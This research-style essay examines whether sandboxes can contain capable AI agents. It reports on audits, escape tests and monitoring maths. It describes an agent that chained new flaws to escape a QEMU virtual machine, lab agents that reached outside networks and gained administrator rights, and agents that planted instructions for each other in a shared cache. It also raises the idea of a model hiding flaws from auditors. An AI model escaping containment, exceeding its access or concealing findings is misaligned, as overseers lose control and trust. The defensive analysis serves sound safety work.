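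Dinaburg counts three escapes, though strictly there were two escapes and one crash. The crash came first. No public exploit existed, so the agent wrote its own, which froze the host without giving the agent control. Dinaburg had no doubt that the exploit would have worked after some revision, which is plausible given the two escapes that followed.

The first two results are mainly evidence about patching. The agent used only flaws that somebody already knew about, and a distribution that shipped fixes faster would have closed at least some of them. The third result is much stronger evidence against the isolation code itself, because the agent had to find three new flaws and combine them. Even then, the host was not fully patched, because kernel developers had fixed the fourth flaw without recognising it as a security problem and the fix never reached Debian's kernel.

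The agent worked for about 12 hours. It read source code and research papers, and abandoned approaches that failed. Dinaburg's main job was to restart the machine when it froze.

The set-up limits how far the result applies to a well-run sandbox:

- **The host was a developer's own machine.** It ran services that a dedicated host would not need. The agent tried to get in through a print server with a known flaw, for example, until AppArmor, a Linux tool that restricts what programs can do, stopped it.
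- **Dinaburg had turned off the processor protections.** These stop programs from exploiting flaws in the hardware to read each other's data. The agent tried to take advantage of this but found the method too unreliable. He describes the final escape in terms of software flaws, so the setting probably mattered less than it first appears.
- **The agent started outside the virtual machine.** It had a login to the guest and could do anything there. Dinaburg chose this arrangement because he expected crashes, and planned to check any final exploit for cheating. An agent confined to the guest would have lost its running work at the first freeze, and might have known less about the host.

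An operator would also notice if a host kept freezing, whereas Dinaburg restarted it. But an agent that needs several attempts to make its exploit reliable on one machine may need only one on the next.

Firecracker did better, as the agent froze the host but did not escape. This is encouraging for small virtual machines, but the guest could still disrupt the host, and the agent's work on Januscape had also begun with a freeze. A single attempt with one model can't establish that Firecracker is secure.

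Dinaburg concludes that people can no longer assume a virtual machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. His test supports this well for an ordinary QEMU installation on a workstation, but there is still little evidence that it holds for a small, promptly patched hypervisor on a dedicated host.

### Escapes from laboratories' test environments

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reviews the year's escapes from AI companies' test environments, mostly at OpenAI, with similar incidents at Anthropic and Google. The escapes involved new flaws, known flaws that nobody had patched, and configuration errors such as gaps in the network rules, so the quality of the isolation code is only part of the problem.

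### How to run and report an audit

An AI audit of a sandbox should cover the complete system that will hold the agent, including its settings and network rules. The published tests suggest a procedure:

1. **Copy the real set-up onto a spare machine.** Record every version and setting. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested separately for the engine and the product around it, because a sound engine can sit inside a badly configured product.
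2. **Define success in advance.** A file on the host that the agent must read gives a clear answer. A crash or a leak of data should count as a separate kind of failure.
3. **Check that the auditor can find flaws.** Run the same model on an older version with a known flaw, or on a copy with a planted one. Marchand and colleagues' benchmark does this for containers. In May, Andronchik and Lokhmakov knew of no equivalent for gVisor or Firecracker.
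4. **Search the source code and attack from inside.** Agents that read one file each, as in Anthropic's searches, can find flaws that nobody has yet learned to exploit. An agent inside the sandbox can find a configuration error that isn't in the source code at all.
5. **Reproduce and check every finding.** Keep a log of the failed attempts too, since they are the evidence behind a clean result.

The auditors also have to decide whether to give the agent internet access. Dinaburg did, but Anthropic did not in its searches. Access makes the test harder for the sandbox to pass, but it also lets an agent that escapes reach other systems. Auditors can get most of the benefit of access by downloading the source code and relevant papers beforehand.

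Carlini and colleagues give developers up to 90 days plus another 45 to fix a flaw before they publish the details. In the meantime, they publish a hash of each report, a short code calculated from the full text. Once the report is public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same text when it published the hash. This lets outsiders hold a company to its claims without revealing the flaw to attackers, but outsiders can't check whether the flaw is real until the report comes out.

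A clean result needs just as much detail, because "the model found no escape" could describe ten minutes' work or a month's. The report should state at least five things:

| What to state | Why it matters | In the Trail of Bits test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Another model may find what this one missed, especially a stronger one | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Budget | Rare successes need many attempts | About 12 hours |
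| Access to source | Reading the code reveals flaws that are hard to find from outside | Yes, with internet access |
| Configuration | Optional features and extra services add ways out | QEMU/KVM on a developer's machine, processor protections off |
| Patch level | A known flaw may be enough | Three levels, from normal use to the latest QEMU source |

The budget should include the number of independent attempts as well as the cost. Suppose 1,000 attempts all fail. If the auditors knew nothing about the success rate beforehand, Laplace's rule gives a chance of m/(1,001 + m) that at least one of the next m attempts by the same model will succeed. This chance is 1% for 10 attempts, 9% for 100 and 50% for 1,000. The rule is too pessimistic for software that has already survived serious testing. Even so, the same audit gives less assurance to a company that will run thousands of agents than to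 one that will run ten.

A useful clean report might therefore read: "In 1,000 attempts costing $20,000, model M, with the source code and no internet access, found no way to read the host's file. We tested version V with the attached settings and all patches up to 1 December. In 20 attempts on an older version with a known escape, M found it 14 times." If M had never found the known escape, the verdict should be "inconclusive", which Andronchik and Lokhmakov record separately from a pass.

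## What a test by one model shows about a stronger one

An operator can audit a sandbox only with models that already exist, but may later use it to hold a stronger one. A clean audit then has the same limit as a long record against human attackers, because both reflect searches by attackers other than the stronger model.

### An auditor that finds almost nothing

Suppose a sandbox has ten flaws, any of which would let an agent out, and the auditing model finds each at a rate of 0.01 a week. After ten weeks, each flaw has a 90% chance of still being there, so about nine remain, and the model then finds one roughly every eleven weeks. There is a 37% chance that the model finds nothing in the first ten weeks, in which case most operators would call the sandbox clean.

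Then the operator puts a stronger model inside, with a rate of 1 a week for each flaw. On average it finds its first flaw after about 19 hours, and it finds nearly six in the first week. A smaller jump in ability would do less damage:

| Confined model's rate, relative to the auditor's | Flaws found in the first week | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.09 | 9% |
| 2 times | 0.18 | 17% |
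| 10 times | 0.9 | 59% |
| 100 times | 5.7 | Over 99.9% |

The operator could make up for a slow auditor with a longer audit. The hundredfold model escapes through a given flaw in its first week only if the audit missed the flaw, which has probability exp(−0.01T) after T weeks, and the model then finds it, which has probability 63%. One auditor would need about 480 weeks, or more than nine years, to bring the chance of escape through any of the ten flaws down to 5%. If their searches were independent, 480 copies could do the same work in a week. But if the auditor's rate for one of the flaws is zero, no number of copies will find it.

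### How far apart successive models are

Several companies have given two models the same task. Carlini and colleagues compared Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Linux kernel, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on current software and hardware with no planted flaws.

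| Task | Earlier model | Later model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of the two lowest levels, about 7,000 entry points | About 250 to 275 | 595 | Just over 2 |
| Full control of a fully patched target, same entry points | 0 | 10 | Probably at least 3 |
| Working Firefox exploits, several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 | About 90 |
| Exploitable Linux kernel flaws | 166 | 948 | 5.7 |
| Attacks on real systems, 226 challenges | 34 | 86 | 2.5 |

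In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 much more in exploits than in crashes. Someone who had measured only crashes would have expected Mythos Preview to be about twice as good, and would have badly underestimated its success at exploiting Firefox. Its ten takeovers against none for Opus 4.6 are harder to interpret, because Opus 4.6 may have had a small chance of success at each entry point and failed at all of them by chance. The counts make a ratio of success rates below about 3 unlikely, but they set no upper limit.

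Irregular's results follow a different pattern. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 63% on the challenges that Irregular had predicted to be easy, up from 14% for the earlier model. The rate rose from 15% to 30% on the medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. The earlier model did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, so the predicted difficulty was a poor guide to what it could do. It would be just as hard to predict how much a new model will gain on one sandbox.

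The kernel comparison is the closest real case to the auditor example. The October run found about 2.4 times as many flaws per dollar as the July run. OpenAI says it used the same research set-up for both models, so the better model probably explains most of that difference. The July run found 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber found 948, at least 782 of which the July run had not found. Developers had added some of those since July, but three months of new code can hardly account for most of them. TechSpot reported that other AI tools had also been searching the kernel for months.

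At least three AI models have searched Firefox for flaws, one after another. An early test with Claude Opus found 22, 14 of them of high severity, and Mythos Preview then reportedly helped find 271, according to wired-gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). After those searches, GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 unknown flaws of high severity and showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026). So a stronger model can find flaws that an earlier audit missed and show that the audit rated others too low. An operator who left a flaw unfixed because it was rated minor therefore has to reassess it.

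Sometimes the results from earlier models give no ratio to extrapolate from. In Anthropic's test on 41 old V8 flaws, every model could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards an exploit inside V8's sandbox. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox, which it did in more than half of the cases. An operator who had tested the sandbox with each earlier model would have seen almost no escapes before Mythos Preview.

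Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). An operator who schedules new audits by extrapolating the trend could therefore be late by half a year or more.

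The estimate is for the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. An earlier version was about as good as GPT-5.5 at these tasks, which misled some people who compared the two models. An audit with an early version can therefore be out of date before the model is released, so the log should record the exact version as well as the model's name.

Newer models aren't better at everything. On an internal test of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, scored lower than the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports. An agent trying to escape would have little need to write good reports.

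### Budgets and missing defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how much a model's apparent ability depends on test conditions. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

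No earlier model had completed a takeover, but Opus 4.6 had completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, so anyone who counted steps could see that a takeover was getting close. Auditors testing sandboxes should likewise record how far each attempt got. "No escape" can describe an auditor that got through two barriers and stopped at the third, or one that never got past the first, and the sandbox with two broken barriers is much more likely to fail against the next model.

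Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. In separate research, AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so every doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. For example, if a model succeeds 10% of the time with 2.5 million tokens and gains 8 points per doubling, it would succeed about 53% of the time with 100 million tokens, which is 5.3 doublings. An audit with the smaller budget would therefore measure only about a fifth of the success rate that the same model reaches with the larger one.

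AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens when it measures how long a task models can handle, because without the cap models succeed too often for the calculation to work. The cap keeps results comparable across models but understates what the models can do.

Low computing budgets can also hide part of the gap between an auditor and its successor. The Decoder reports that AISI found newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, and that the extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent trying to escape a sandbox often can, since it can run its exploit and see whether a forbidden file opens. In July AISI warned that people should always interpret a model's cyber risk together with the test's computing budget, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A sandbox's auditor should have at least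 as large a budget as the agents that will work in it.

AISI's network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which is the best evidence here that strong defences still work. The model's average score for evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for its predecessor, although it had improved at nearly everything else.

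Failures of this kind can be short-lived. In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes industrial control systems. Epoch AI notes that the April version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

### What the defender has and the agent lacks

One objection to the auditor example is that the two models work under different conditions. The auditor has the source code, months to work, and as much computing power as the operator will pay for. The operator fixes whatever the auditor finds. The confined agent has a task to do, limited tools, and perhaps a day.

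These handicaps matter a lot. If they make the stronger model ten times slower, its rate of finding each flaw falls from 1 to 0.1 a week. With nine flaws left and one day to search, it has about a 12% chance of finding a way out if it tries. But an operator who runs a hundred such agents for a day each gives them more than fourteen weeks of searching in total, which makes it almost certain that at least one will find a flaw.

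Some of the defender's advantages are also smaller than they look. The source code of Linux, QEMU and Firecracker is public, so an agent with internet access can read it, and a model may have learned much of it in training. Only the operator's own configuration remains private. More computing power helps if the auditor is slow, but not with flaws the auditor is unable to find.

The defender can also watch. An agent that needs many attempts will probably cause crashes or strange network traffic, and somebody can shut it down. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and monitors stop the agent after half of its failed attempts. The chance that it gets out before they stop it is s/(s + 0.5(1 − s)):

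| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of escape despite monitoring |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 80% | 89% |

Monitoring works very well against the weakest of these agents, which would otherwise escape eventually, but it does little against the strongest, which usually escapes before making a noticeable mistake. An operator who has only watched clumsy attempts may therefore overestimate how well monitoring works.

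Someone also has to act on what the monitors show. Green recounts that a team at OpenAI saw an agent posting to an unauthorised message board in late May 2026 and did nothing. The company stepped in only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the service they were using. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The operator can have the stronger model audit the sandbox before anyone relies on it. The auditor is then as capable as the agent the sandbox has to contain, but the audit itself must run in an environment that only weaker models have tested. The operator can limit the danger by doing the first audit on a machine with no network connection and nothing worth stealing, and wiping it afterwards. The method also depends on the model reporting what it finds. A model that wanted to escape later would have a reason to hide a flaw. The operator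 could plant known flaws to check for this, but the check would work only if the model couldn't tell which flaws were planted.

### When layers fail together

Operators who doubt one barrier often add others. An agent with a 10% chance of breaking each of three barriers gets through all of them 0.1% of the time if they fail independently, but 10% of the time if a single flaw defeats all three.

Layers can depend on each other because they share code, as when a container and its system-call filter rely on the same kernel. They may share a service. Green describes how OpenAI's agents had one permitted route to the outside, through a server that supplied software packages, and how flaws in that server made the internet reachable. However well each sandbox isolated its own agent, all of them depended on that server. Layers may also share an auditor, and a kind of flaw that the auditing model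 tends to miss can then be present in all of them.

Even layers with nothing else in common all depend on how able the agent is. Suppose an operator believes there is a 90% chance that a new model is about as good as the auditor, with a 5% chance of breaking each of three layers, and a 10% chance that it is much better, with an 80% chance against each. On average, each layer fails 12.5% of the time, and multiplying the three failure rates together gives a 0.2% chance that all three fail. But the much better model would break all three about half the time, and there is a 10% chance of facing it, so the true chance is about 5%, or 26 times higher. Nearly all the risk comes from the case in which the model is much better than the auditor, because every layer is then weaker than the operator expected.

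A fourth layer that only takes patience to get through would probably fail in the same case, since stronger models do tedious work quickly. A barrier whose strength doesn't depend on the attacker's skill adds more protection. Unplugging the network cable is a crude example, and it works equally well against both models as long as the cable stays unplugged.

Using different auditors can reduce one of these dependencies. When AISI had several leading models attack a copy of its systems, every model found something worth fixing, and different models had different strengths. An operator could have a different model audit each layer or, better, have every model audit every layer. If two models from different companies keep finding the same flaws and little else, that is some evidence that few flaws of the kind they can find remain.

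### Whether sandboxing can be enough

Dinaburg concluded from his test at Trail of Bits that a virtual machine alone is no longer enough to contain an agent. He recommends treating capable agents as an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled attackers who keep working on one target. He argues that a useful agent needs the host to let it exchange files, show its screen and usually reach a network, and that each of these involves software the agent can attack. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, writes "It won't work" and quotes Dinaburg's remark that even running with a display adds exploitable code.

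This is a strong case against the virtual machine that a developer sets up in an afternoon, but a weaker one against sandboxing in general, because the operator can remove most of those features. After Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU with few features, his agent needed three new flaws, and it never got out of Firecracker. Supporters of sandboxing can fairly say that nobody has yet published an escape from a small, fully patched hypervisor on a dedicated, closely watched machine. But until Mythos Preview did it, nobody had published a reliable escape from V8's sandbox by a language model either.

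Better isolation code doesn't stop agents from influencing each other through resources they share, a problem Green raises in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He describes agents in separately isolated sandboxes that left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, which changed what the other agents did. Green thinks email or shared documents could also carry such instructions, and that this would provide the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. An agent in a perfect virtual machine could then affect the outside world through an agent with more access.

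An operator can remove a shared cache, but removing every such route is harder, because an agent is useful only if some person or program reads its output. Even a thorough audit of the hypervisor doesn't test the route through that output.

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sees strategies that humans could not come up with as the central difficulty in restricting an AI's options. A weaker AI auditor can add to the strategies that people test, but a stronger model may still find some that the auditor could not. Carlsmith therefore treats restricting options as one of several safeguards, along with giving AIs safe motivations and making good behaviour more attractive to them.

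Motivation seems to make a large difference in practice. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, and that simple mitigations cut this by up to 96%. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Cyber, without special safety instructions, stayed within its limits in 99.93% of OpenAI's test cases, up from 94.49% for its predecessor. In 10,000 similar cases, that would still mean about seven violations, down from about 550. Better behaviour reduces the number of attempts a sandbox has to withstand, but the remaining attempts come from a more capable model.

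### What a margin of safety would be

An engineer who expects a cable to carry one tonne may build it to hold ten. The margin allows for unexpected loads and mistakes in the calculation. A sandbox's margin is the gap between what it takes to break out and what the confined agents can do in all the time they spend inside.

The survival model gives a rough upper bound on the chance that a confined model finds a way out. If an auditor searches for T weeks and finds nothing, its total rate of finding flaws is below 3/T a week with 95% confidence, because at a higher rate a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. If the confined model finds each flaw at most k times as fast as the auditor, and its agents run for a combined t weeks, the chance that they find a way out is at most about 3kt/T.

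| Confined model's speed, k | Total agent time, t | Clean audit needed for a 1% risk, T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 300 weeks |
| 2 | 1 week | 600 weeks |
| 100 | 1 week | 30,000 weeks |
| 100 | 10 weeks | 300,000 weeks |

The third row has the same k and t as the earlier example, where 480 weeks were enough. That example needed less searching partly because the accepted risk was 5%, but mainly because the number of flaws and the auditor's rate were known. A thousand copies of the auditor could do 30,000 weeks of searching in 30 weeks, so the search in the third row would take a lot of computation but is not unrealistic.

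T comes from the audit's log and t from the operator's plans, but the audit doesn't measure k. A clean result is compatible with a confined model that is twice as fast as the auditor, a hundred times as fast, or able to find flaws the auditor could never find. In the last case k has no upper limit and the formula gives no assurance. The operator has to argue for a value of k on other grounds, and critics need to be able to challenge that argument.

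One possible basis is the record of earlier generations of models. The operator could take twenty sandboxes that one model had found clean and let the next model attack them in their original state. If it escaped from eight, the operator would be reckless to assume that the generation after that will escape from none. The ratios for Firefox and Linux are rough evidence of this kind, and they suggest that a k of 2 is too optimistic for exploit development.

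Another option is to overload the sandbox on purpose, as engineers do when they test cables, by giving the auditor the full source code, hints about suspicious functions and a copy of the sandbox with one layer switched off. Irregular did something similar when it disabled a browser's content sandbox. GPT-6 Astra then broke the JavaScript engine underneath, so the browser's remaining protection depends on the layer that was disabled. Holding with two of its three layers missing would be stronger evidence that a sandbox has a safety margin than passing only with all three in place.

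Any margin also shrinks as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. AISI revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. Suppose an escape would take a skilled person 160 hours, and the auditor can reliably complete tasks that take people 10 hours. Closing that gap takes four doublings, or 32 months on the first estimate and 19 on the second. A model seven months ahead of the trend would leave the operator about a year. Even this is generous, because the estimates use an 80% success rate, and an agent with a thousand copies may need to succeed only once.

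An operator who can't defend any value of k can still limit the consequences of a failure. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from its agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Running a model on a machine with no passwords, no customer data and no route to other systems limits the damage from an escape, and the operator can do this without knowing how good the next model will be.
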